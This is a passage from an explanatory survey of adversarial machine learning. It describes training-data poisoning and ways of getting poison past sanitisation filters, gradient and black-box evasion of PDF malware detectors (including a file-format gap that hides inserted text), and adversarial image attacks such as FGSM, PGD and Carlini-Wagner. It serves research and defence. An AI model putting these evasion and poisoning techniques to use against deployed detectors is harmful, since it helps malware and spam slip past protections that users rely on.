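An attacker may be able to change training labels but not the examples themselves. Most randomly chosen flips do little damage, and trying every combination is infeasible because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten labels out of 1,000. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert treated the choice as an optimisation problem and gave an algorithm for finding the flips that most increase an SVM's error.

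Later comparisons suggest that attackers who control only the labels can raise the error much less than those who control the whole example. In the 2012 digit experiments, the error after the first step came from one random label flip, and changing the image itself then raised it considerably. Label flips also did poorly in the later tests of filtered training data described below.

In 2015 Xiao and colleagues attacked the LASSO, a linear learner that penalises the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The penalty sets the weights of less useful features to exactly zero, so the LASSO also selects features. Poisoning can therefore change which features the model uses, as well as shift its boundary. A well-placed training example can make a useless feature look informative, or make a useful one look redundant so that the model may ignore it.

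### Poisoning a model before its training has finished

The equations for the SVM rely on its loss being convex, which guarantees that training can reach the lowest possible loss. Neural networks don't have this guarantee. The calculation also requires solving equations with a matrix that has a row and a column for every weight, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Some methods avoid writing out the matrix, but they still require training until the optimality conditions hold almost exactly, which is rarely practical for a large network.

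Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dropped the requirement that training should finish. Their attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps T, each of which moves the weights a little way down the gradient:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t)

where g(t) is the gradient of the training loss and η the step size. The attacker then goes back through the steps from last to first, adding up how a small change in the poisoned example would have altered each one. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the attacker recovers them on the way by undoing the steps. The result is the gradient that the attack needs, and the work grows only in proportion to T. Between 60 and 200 steps were enough in the experiments.

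One test used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with 100 emails for training and up to 20 poisoned ones added. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network with ten hidden units. On a second data set, of ransomware and harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

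The attacks also transferred between learners. Examples computed against one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other, and noticeable but smaller damage to the network. Examples computed against the network harmed the linear classifiers much less. Judging by these three learners, an attacker who does not know which learner the target uses would do better to compute examples against a linear one.

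When logistic regression was trained on 1,000 clean handwritten digits from all ten classes, adding fewer than 60 poisoned examples nearly doubled its error, while random label flips raised it much less. The effect per poisoned example was far weaker than in the 2012 runs, but the learner, task and training set size also differed. In another version, the attacker wanted 8s classified as 3s and did not care about other digits. Adding fewer than 40 poisoned examples raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. Muñoz-González and colleagues also computed poisoned examples directly against a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, but presented this only as a proof of concept.

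### A limit on the damage behind a filter

None of these attackers faced sanitisation, in which the model's owner discards unusual examples before training. Sanitisation would remove an email at x = 80 when all the others lie between 0 and 10. That leaves the question of how much damage an attacker can still do with examples that look ordinary enough to keep.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, sought a result that would hold for every attack on a given filter. Their filter removes examples that are too far from the average of their own class, measured both by overall distance and by distance along the line connecting the two class averages. The learner then trains an SVM on the remaining examples.

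Take any fixed model θ, and let ε be the number of poisoned examples per clean one. However the attacker chooses the poison, the total loss of θ on the mixed data, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most

U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε × (highest loss of any example that passes the filter)

The learner picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's total can't exceed θ's, which is at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so the learned model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed U(θ). Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.02, no example that passes the filter has a loss above 1.5 under θ, and ε is 0.03. Then U(θ) is 0.065. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack can push the error on the clean data above 6.5%.

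Any θ gives a valid limit, and the algorithm searches for the lowest limit. It finds the permitted example on which the current model does worst, adjusts the model to do better on it, and repeats. The examples it finds also form an attack. If this attack does almost as much damage as the limit allows, no other attack can do much more.

The limit is approximate because it assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on clean training data, and that the filter removes no clean examples that matter. Calculating it also requires the clean data, which the owner of a poisoned data set does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a tool for the design stage.

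They first gave the filter an unrealistic advantage by letting it use the true class averages, unaffected by poison, and set it to remove about 30% of the data. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the error stayed at or below 4% under every attack they tried, even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The proven upper limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. But on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative, 3 poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful review that is no further from the average than a genuine one.

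A real filter has to calculate the averages from data that may be poisoned. With up to 5 poisoned images per 100, the digit classifier was still safe. With 30 per 100, the attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the animals. The poisoned images shifted their class's average, which turned the line between the two averages, so the filter accepted images far outside the original region.

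### Poison that passes five filters

Thirty poisoned examples per hundred is a large share. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) allowed at most three and tried to get them past five filters. Each filter removed 5% of the data from each class. Two were the distance tests from the year before. The others removed examples that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, examples that did not share the main patterns of variation in the data, and examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

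Putting the poisoned examples close together defeats the neighbour test, since each then has plenty of near neighbours. It also helps against the other two new filters, because a large enough cluster influences both the model and the patterns that the filters rely on. For SVMs and logistic regression with two classes, Koh and colleagues prove that copies of just two poisoned examples, one for each class, can produce any model that many different ones could, if the regions that a filter accepts are fixed and convex. Removing duplicates would not help the defender much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

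The distance tests are harder to distort, because 3 examples in 100 hardly move an average. The attacker instead looks for the most harmful examples that the filter would accept. One of the three attacks uses a gradient like that of Biggio and colleagues, and moves each example back to the nearest acceptable point after every step.

The other two attacks start from the model that the attacker wants the learner to end up with. This decoy model should do badly on the test data but fit the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not make the learner choose it. Koh and colleagues produced candidates by training on clean data mixed with mislabelled test examples. A learner settles on a model when the pulls of all the training examples on its weights cancel out. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the poison must therefore satisfy

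(average pull of the clean data) + ε × (average pull of the poison) = 0

at the decoy model. For an SVM, finding the two examples that come closest to this is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. The third attack instead adapts the 2017 algorithm, and accepts only examples that the decoy model would fit well. This keeps them from standing out to the filter that removes badly fitted examples.

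Koh and colleagues tested the attacks on Enron, a set of 4,137 training emails, and on the IMDB reviews. The table gives the test errors with 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, in each case against the filter that coped best:

| Attack | Error on Enron spam data | Error on IMDB reviews | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| 2017 algorithm, improved for word counts | 10.0% | – | – |
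| Gradient | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| Decoy model, cancelling pulls | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Decoy model, adapted 2017 algorithm | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The best attack multiplied the spam filter's error by eight. As with the attack on SpamBayes, the resulting error is far above the unavoidable minimum given by Kearns and Li's bound. The 29.2% on IMDB is not directly comparable with the previous year's 23%, because the earlier data filter removed about six times as much data and used the true averages.

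Penalising large weights more heavily is a common way to limit the influence of single examples, but it often made these attacks more damaging because the model became less able to fit both the poisoned and the clean data.

The attacker in these tests had considerable advantages, including access to the clean training data and the test set. When the owner's training procedure or loss function differed from what the attacker expected, the attacks still got past four filters, but the filter that removes badly fitted examples reduced the damage significantly. The filters were also fully automatic, and a person reading the poisoned emails might well notice something wrong, because the emails were lists of word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

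The two studies agree about which data are vulnerable. With 3 poisoned examples per 100, the gradient attack raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but had no appreciable effect on the 1s and 7s. Depending on the task, a filter that removes outliers can be anything from nearly sufficient to nearly useless, and the owner cannot tell which from the filter alone.

### Deep networks are harder to degrade

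In 2022 these attacks still worked best on models with convex losses. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) write in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that this is because some of the methods depend on convexity and many compute poisoned examples one at a time, which takes too long for large data sets. Decoy models are also hard to obtain for deep networks, because the usual method is to flip labels, which networks seem to withstand.

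Lu and colleagues update the attacker and the model in turn, and each update of the attacker takes into account how the model would respond. The attacker is a neural network that can generate tens of thousands of poisoned examples in a single pass. They report that this attack is significantly more effective than earlier ones and at least ten times as fast, but they list as a limitation that accuracy does not fall by much more than the share of poisoned data. In the Enron test, by contrast, 3 poisoned emails per 100 lowered the SVM's accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

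Part of the reason may be that good poison is harder to find for a deep network. But the condition for reaching a decoy model also points to a limit that no search can overcome. Suppose the clean data pull the weights away from the decoy with a strength of 0.3, and no permitted example can pull them back with a strength above 5. The attacker then needs at least 0.3/5 = 0.06 poisoned examples per clean one, or 6 per 100. With only 3 per 100, the attacker cannot reach the decoy, whichever examples they choose. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines limits on attacks that steer training towards a chosen model.

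A network's flexibility may also protect it, because a large network can often fit a few odd examples without changing its answers elsewhere. Heavier penalties hurt the SVM because it could no longer fit both kinds of data. The evidence that flexibility helps is weak, since the small network on Spambase lost less accuracy than the linear models but the one on the ransomware data did not.

Deep networks are much less robust if someone can alter the existing training data. In work on "unlearnable examples", people who do not want others to train on their images change each image slightly so that a network learns little of use from it. The optimisation problem is almost the same as for adding examples, but these changes often cover the entire training set, whereas an attacker who can only add examples leaves the clean ones in place. Lu and colleagues note that this seemingly minor difference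 can greatly affect performance.

### Data that resist poisoning without a filter

Some data sets withstand the best known attacks even when the learner is linear and nobody filters the data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked out the optimal attack for normally distributed classes. They proved that a linear learner can be robust if the classes are far apart, the examples within each class vary little, and the set of examples the attacker may submit is small.

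The one-feature spam filter shows why all three matter. Suppose legitimate emails have values within 1 of their average, 0, spam has values within 1 of its average, 10, and the attacker adds 3 emails labelled legitimate for every 100 real ones. If no email can have a value above 15, the threshold rises only from 5 to about 5.2, and the filter still catches all the spam. Some spam would have fallen between 5 and 5.2 if the spam had varied more, and much more would have if its average had been closer to 5. If the attacker can submit values up to 300, the threshold rises to about 9.4 and the filter begins to miss spam, even though the classes are as compact as before.

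According to Suya and colleagues, these conditions largely explain why the same attacks do much more damage on some benchmark data sets than on others. They also fit the earlier results, since the 1s and 7s form well-separated classes and the film reviews do not. An owner could limit the attacker by dropping the thousands of words that barely help predict whether a review is positive. But if the learner uses the training data to choose which words to drop, as the LASSO does, the attacker can poison that step too.

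## 2013 to 2018: Evasion by gradient, from malware detectors to deep networks

The poisoning attacks in the previous section use gradients to calculate how changing a training example would alter the model. Evasion needs a simpler calculation, because the model stays the same and only the input changes.

Training a neural network involves calculating how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate how the classifier's score g would change if each feature of an input x changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient of g with respect to x. If a high score means "malicious", the attacker moves x a short step against the gradient, recalculates the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the attack budget runs out.

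For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so following it means adding the best good words. For other classifiers, the gradient changes from point to point. Suppose a detector's score is 3 − x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ count two kinds of object in a file, and the file starts with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Adding more of the second kind changes nothing, but adding one of the first lowers the score to 2, and then adding either kind lowers it further. With two of each, the score is −1 and the file evades detection.

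### Adding keywords to malicious PDFs

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) applied this method to detectors of malicious PDFs. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey that Biggio co-wrote, that paper was the first to use a gradient-based procedure to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to evasion by optimisation, before researchers found the same weakness in deep networks.

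The attacker looks for the x that minimises

ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

Here x⁰ is the original malicious file and ĝ is the score, either from the target or from a surrogate model. The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ. The function k shrinks towards zero as x moves away from xᵢ, and h sets how quickly. The second term therefore rewards the attacker for getting close to legitimate files, and λ sets the weight of this reward.

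The attacker needs this pull because a classifier's score is almost arbitrary in regions with no training data. An attacker who only follows the gradient may end up in such a region, on a flat stretch where the score is still "malicious" and no direction lowers it. Near legitimate files, the score is more reliable and usually low. Biggio and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image of a 3, altered to make an SVM classify it as a 7. Without the pull, the altered image fooled the SVM but hardly resembled a 7, whereas with it the image became a visible mixture of the two digits.

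The condition x ≥ x⁰ comes from the PDF format. Removing an object can corrupt a file, but anyone can append a new version with extra objects. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred, so the attacker could only raise these counts, and d_max was the number of keywords added.

The researchers collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, trained on half and tested on the other half. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector almost always got past the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", because the gradient of a linear classifier never changes. SVMs with curved boundaries took more added keywords to evade.

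Neural networks seemed even more robust, by a wide margin, only because the search failed. The network's final step converts a number h into a score g between 0 and 1, and the slope of that step is g(1 − g). At the boundary, where g is 0.5, the slope is 0.25. If h is 10, g is 0.99995 and the slope is about 5,500 times smaller, so moving the input hardly changes the score and the search stops. When Biggio and colleagues added the pull towards legitimate files, it gave the search a direction to follow and the attack worked considerably better against the networks, although against the linear SVM the pull only wasted part of the budget.

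An attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier, but not its training data or weights, did almost as well. This attacker collected 100 PDFs, used the target classifier to label them, trained a surrogate on those labels and computed the attack on the surrogate.

### Malware that still has to work

These attacks altered lists of keyword counts, not files. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked the online detector PDFRate with real PDFs. PDFRate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that each vote on whether a file is malicious, and its score is the share that vote "malicious". It uses 202 features, 135 of which its designers had described. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of them freely and only increase another 33.

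They exploited a difference between PDFRate and the programs that display PDFs. A PDF ends with a short trailer that gives the location of an index of the file's objects. A display program jumps from the trailer to the index and skips everything between them, but PDFRate scans the whole file for patterns. Text inserted in the gap therefore changes the features without affecting what the file does. For example, writing "obj obj" there raises PDFRate's count of objects by two.

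The features depend on each other, so the attacker could not always produce a file with the feature values that the optimisation calculated. In one case the calculated file size was −426,760 bytes, and the real file had 26,782. Šrndić and Laskov got as close as they could, and used Wepawet, an analysis service, to confirm that every altered file was still malicious.

The attacker could use mimicry or the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues. In mimicry, the attacker copied as many features as possible from each of 30 harmless PDFs, one PDF at a time, and submitted the version that did best on a local model. For the gradient method, the attacker trained an SVM as a surrogate and attacked that, because a random forest's output jumps whenever a tree changes its vote and so has no gradient.

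Šrndić and Laskov tested 100 malicious files that were already in PDFRate's training data, and all but three scored 100% before the attacks. Mimicry lowered the median score to 42% when the attacker knew only the features, and to 28% when the attacker also had the training data and the learning algorithm. The gradient attack lowered it to about 34% with the features alone and 29% with the training data as well. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as harmless in every case except the weakest mimicry attack.

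Attacks computed on the surrogate SVM worked nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge, even though the SVM was trained on other PDFs and labelled only 61% of PDFRate's own training files correctly. But the operator could have easily stopped these particular files by checking for text between the index and the trailer.

PDFRate's designers had proposed training the detector on simulated attacks. This worked when the simulation matched the attack, but otherwise the detector identified fewer than 10% of the disguised files. The good results of Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters may also have depended on such a match.

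The attack in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) needed neither the gradient nor the gap in the file format. The attacker can submit any number of files and see the score of each, while the operator does not react. An evolutionary search program starts with 48 copies of a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces objects in each, taking new ones from three harmless PDFs. It runs each copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader, to check whether the copy still contacts the same internet addresses as the original. The program discards the copies that no longer work, keeps those with the best scores and alters them again, for up to 20 generations. It reuses sequences of changes that succeed on one file as starting points for the next.

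Xu and colleagues used local copies of two detectors to avoid flooding public services with malware. One was a reimplementation of PDFRate, and the other was Hidost, an SVM whose features record which paths exist in a file's tree of objects. Hidost's designers built it to resist evasion. Under the strongest mimicry attack they could think of, it missed 30 of 5,000 malicious files instead of 28.

| | PDFRate copy | Hidost |
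| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious files detected before the attack | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Detected after the attack | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Average search time per file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Files whose disguised versions also got past the other detector | 2 | 388 |

The first row is 100% because the researchers kept only files that both detectors caught. Hidost had flagged 502 of the 1,384 working files they started from, so it was already weak on this collection. The 500 files are less than 5% of the original archive, mostly because few of the others showed network activity in the sandbox. A malware author would have less trouble than the researchers did checking whether a file still works.

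Inserting a single page got 155 of the files past PDFRate. In one example, added pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43, and the most influential change was the increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Malware authors seldom include text, so PDFRate had learned from its training data to treat a file without fonts as suspicious, although a lack of fonts has nothing to do with what makes a PDF dangerous. Xu and colleagues called such features "non-robust".

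### Changes to images that nobody can see

People had long known that spammers could get past a filter by adding words to an email, but it was more surprising that an imperceptible change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called these altered images "adversarial examples", a term researchers still use.

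They looked for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of r. This is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) and tried different values of c. A large c keeps the change small, and a small c makes it more likely that the label changes.

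The method produced an adversarial example for every image the researchers tried, on every network. For AlexNet, which was trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, the average change per pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. In the published examples, AlexNet classified every altered photograph as an ostrich.

On handwritten digits from MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel were enough to make a network get every image wrong. Random changes of that size do almost nothing. Even random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits nearly unreadable, left 51% of them correctly labelled.

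Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, and computed changes to the test images against one of the first two. The error rates were:

| Change to the images | Network under attack | Other size, same half | Same size, other half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
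| Smallest successful change (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to the network trained on other images. Making them about 60% larger raised that network's error from 5.9% to 43%. An attacker who cannot inspect the target therefore has good reason to make larger changes than are needed to fool the surrogate.

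### One step in the direction of the signs

Searching for the smallest change took a lot of computing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign() replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. Every pixel gets brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. The budget limits the change to any one pixel, not the total change or the number of pixels changed.

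The method follows from an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Take a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and weights of +1 or −1. If the attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01, every change adds 0.01 to the score, and the score moves by 10. With ten inputs, the same changes would move it by only 0.1. In general, the score moves by

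ε · m · n

where m is the average size of the weights and n the number of inputs. No single input changes noticeably, but there are many of them and they all push the same way. With random noise of the same size, about half the changes cancel the other half, and the score typically moves by only 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the best possible attack within its budget. When such a classifier told 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers deliberately choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easier to train. A step calculated as if the network were linear should then do a lot of damage, and it did:

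| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout neural network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair because MNIST digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read them easily. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a large network, classified one photograph, using an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

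### Many small steps

A single step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way. If the loss curves, the attacker may overshoot or miss a better direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = P( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

α is the size of a step, and P moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever it leaves the budget. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, P keeps it between 0.47 and 0.53 however many steps push it upwards. Biggio and colleagues had already used this kind of correction in 2013, with keyword counts instead of pixels. The version for images became a standard test after Madry and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They started from random points within the budget, so that a bad starting point would not make a network look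 robust.

Madry and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, the single-step fast gradient sign method lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 32.7%, while PGD, which takes several steps, lowered it to 3.5%. Testing with only the single-step attack would have given a robust accuracy about nine times higher than testing with PGD.

Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest change in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack has the same two parts as that of Szegedy and colleagues, one for the size of the change and one for the wrong label, but they tested many versions of the second part and chose this one:

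minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · max( Z_other − Z_t, −κ )

D measures the size of the change δ, Z_t is the network's score for the class the attacker wants, and Z_other is the highest score of any other class. If the image scores 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog", the second part is 3, and reducing it raises "dog" relative to "cat". The second part stops decreasing once the two scores are equal if κ is 0, or once "dog" leads by 10 if κ is 10. A larger κ makes the change larger, but the altered image is more likely to fool another network too.

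The Z scores are the scores the network computes before converting them into probabilities. When the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, their slope nearly vanishes, which stopped the 2013 attack on neural networks. The Z scores still have a usable slope in these cases. Carlini and Wagner also rewrote each pixel as a function that can only take values between 0 and 1, which kept the search within the permitted range, and they searched for the best c separately for each image.

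Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack, which minimise the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean length of the change, and the largest change to any pixel, respectively. They report that all three succeeded on 100% of attempts, even against defensive distillation, a popular defence at the time, and with smaller changes than earlier attacks had needed. The attacks succeed more often than single-step attacks but are slower, because each image takes many rounds of optimisation.

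### Attacking a network through its answers

All these methods need the network's gradient, which the owner of an online service does not reveal. An attacker can instead build a surrogate and rely on transfer. Papernot and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), showed how to do this with little data. The attacker starts with a few images, gets labels for them from the target and trains a surrogate on those labels. The attacker then shifts a copy of each image in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, gets labels for the new images and trains the surrogate again. The new images concentrate where the surrogate's estimate of the target's boundary is uncertain. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

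They tried this on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that train a classifier on data a customer uploads. MetaMind's service mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. These were easier targets than a company's own image classifier, because the researchers had uploaded the training data themselves and the task was to recognise handwritten digits. But they could not inspect the trained models and had only the labels the services returned.

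Transfer is less dependable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that large image networks often misclassified adversarial examples computed on one another but seldom gave the label the attacker had chosen. Computing the attack against several surrogates at once helped, presumably because a change that fools all of them is less likely to exploit a quirk of one.

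An attacker can also estimate the gradient by querying the target, if it returns scores. The attacker raises one pixel slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two results. Chen and colleagues used this method in a 2017 attack called ZOO. A full estimate takes two queries per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single step would take more than half a million queries. ZOO therefore estimated the gradient for only some of the pixels at a time. Ilyas and colleagues (2018) changed all the pixels at once in random directions and averaged the results, which gives a rougher estimate with far fewer queries.

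Some services return only a label, which is all that an attack published by Brendel and colleagues in 2017 needs. The attacker starts with an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small random steps, undoing any step that corrects the label. The image ends up close to the original, just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek's spammer also worked back from an accepted email towards the ideal one, but had words to test instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

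### Why small changes work

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets that are extremely improbable but, like the rational numbers among the real ones, close to every point. This would explain why networks do well on ordinary test images. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change to its input. The limit is 2.75 for the first layer, and the limits for all eight layers multiply to almost 800,000. Limits this high allow for great instability, but the researchers stressed that they do not prove that adversarial examples exist, while low limits would rule them out.

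Networks trained on different images have no reason to share the same pockets of misclassified inputs, so pockets do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image further and further along the fast gradient sign direction, they found long continuous stretches of wrong answers rather than pockets. On their linear account, the direction of a change matters and the exact point does not, so one change should work on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later reported such changes, each nearly invisible and able to make a network mislabel most natural images. The changes also worked on networks other than the one used to find them.

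To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier. They took adversarial examples that fooled a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear model and an RBF network, which makes confident predictions only near points it has learned. When these models were also wrong, the linear model predicted the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linearity was a major cause of transfer, but not the only one.

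The RBF network also supports their account. It got 55.4% of the fast gradient sign examples wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. Averaging a group of twelve networks still left an error rate of 91.1%, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of single networks. A model that also learned what real digits look like had an error rate of 97.5%, which counts against the idea that such learning prevents these errors.

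In 2016, Tanay and Griffin pointed out a gap in the linear argument. More inputs increase the effect of an attack, but they also increase the difference between real images of different classes. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose a typical cat and a typical dog differ by 0.5 on each input, always in the direction of the weight. Their scores then differ by 500, so the attacker's change of 10 is trivial. The attack works only if the classifier gives weight to features on which the classes hardly differ. High dimension makes this possible but does not explain why training would produce such a classifier.

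Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation for adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain many faint patterns, which they called non-robust features, that help predict the class but that people do not notice. A network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. The missing fonts in malicious PDFs are a close parallel, except that anyone can see how to change them.

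To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person; a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The only useful link between images and labels was in the small changes, so these must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats. A stricter version used the same wrong class for every dog, so that the visible content consistently matched the wrong label, but accuracy was still 44%.

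This also explains why an attack made for one network can work on another, since different networks trained on the same kind of images will learn many of the same faint patterns. A defence that makes a network ignore these patterns also removes information that helps it classify ordinary images.

It is less clear that people cannot recognise the patterns. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists earlier findings that networks trained on adversarial examples produce changes that make more sense to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that the changes contain recognisable features even without such training. Averaging the changes computed on many networks revealed shapes such as a frog. The study does not rule out other causes, and a shape that appears only after averaging could be just one part of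 each change, with the rest causing most of the effect on any single network.

Not all adversarial examples contain useful features. In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing that helped it classify real images. These examples fit the older idea of a flaw peculiar to one network. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the target can use either kind, but one who relies on a surrogate needs the kind that transfers.

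## 2017 to 2026: Robustness claims that stronger attacks overturned

A weak attack can miss input changes that would fool a classifier, making the classifier look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, so testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on it.

Suppose an attack makes a classifier mislabel 40 of 100 images, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 60%. A second attack succeeds on only 30 images, but the first attack failed on 15 of those. Together they succeed on 55 images, which lowers the upper bound to 45%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends counting this way, using the best attack for each image instead of the best attack overall. A third attack might lower the bound again, and even if every further attack failed,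 the true value could still be below 45%.

A lower bound requires a proof. If someone proves that the classifier labels 30 of the 100 images correctly under every allowed change, the true value lies between 30% and 45%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes proofs as sound but much harder to apply in practice, and most designers of defences relied on failed attacks as evidence of robustness.

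### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that their defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. To build it, the designer trains one network and uses its output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size. An image of a 7 might be labelled "80% 7, 20% 1". During training, both networks divide their class scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The second network stops dividing after training.

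With T at 100, the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, and they stay that large when the division by T stops. If the score for "cat" is 3 higher than the score for "dog", the network gives "dog" a probability of about 5%. If it is 300 higher, the probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, which stops gradient attacks. Papernot and colleagues knew that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and offered this as the explanation for its success.

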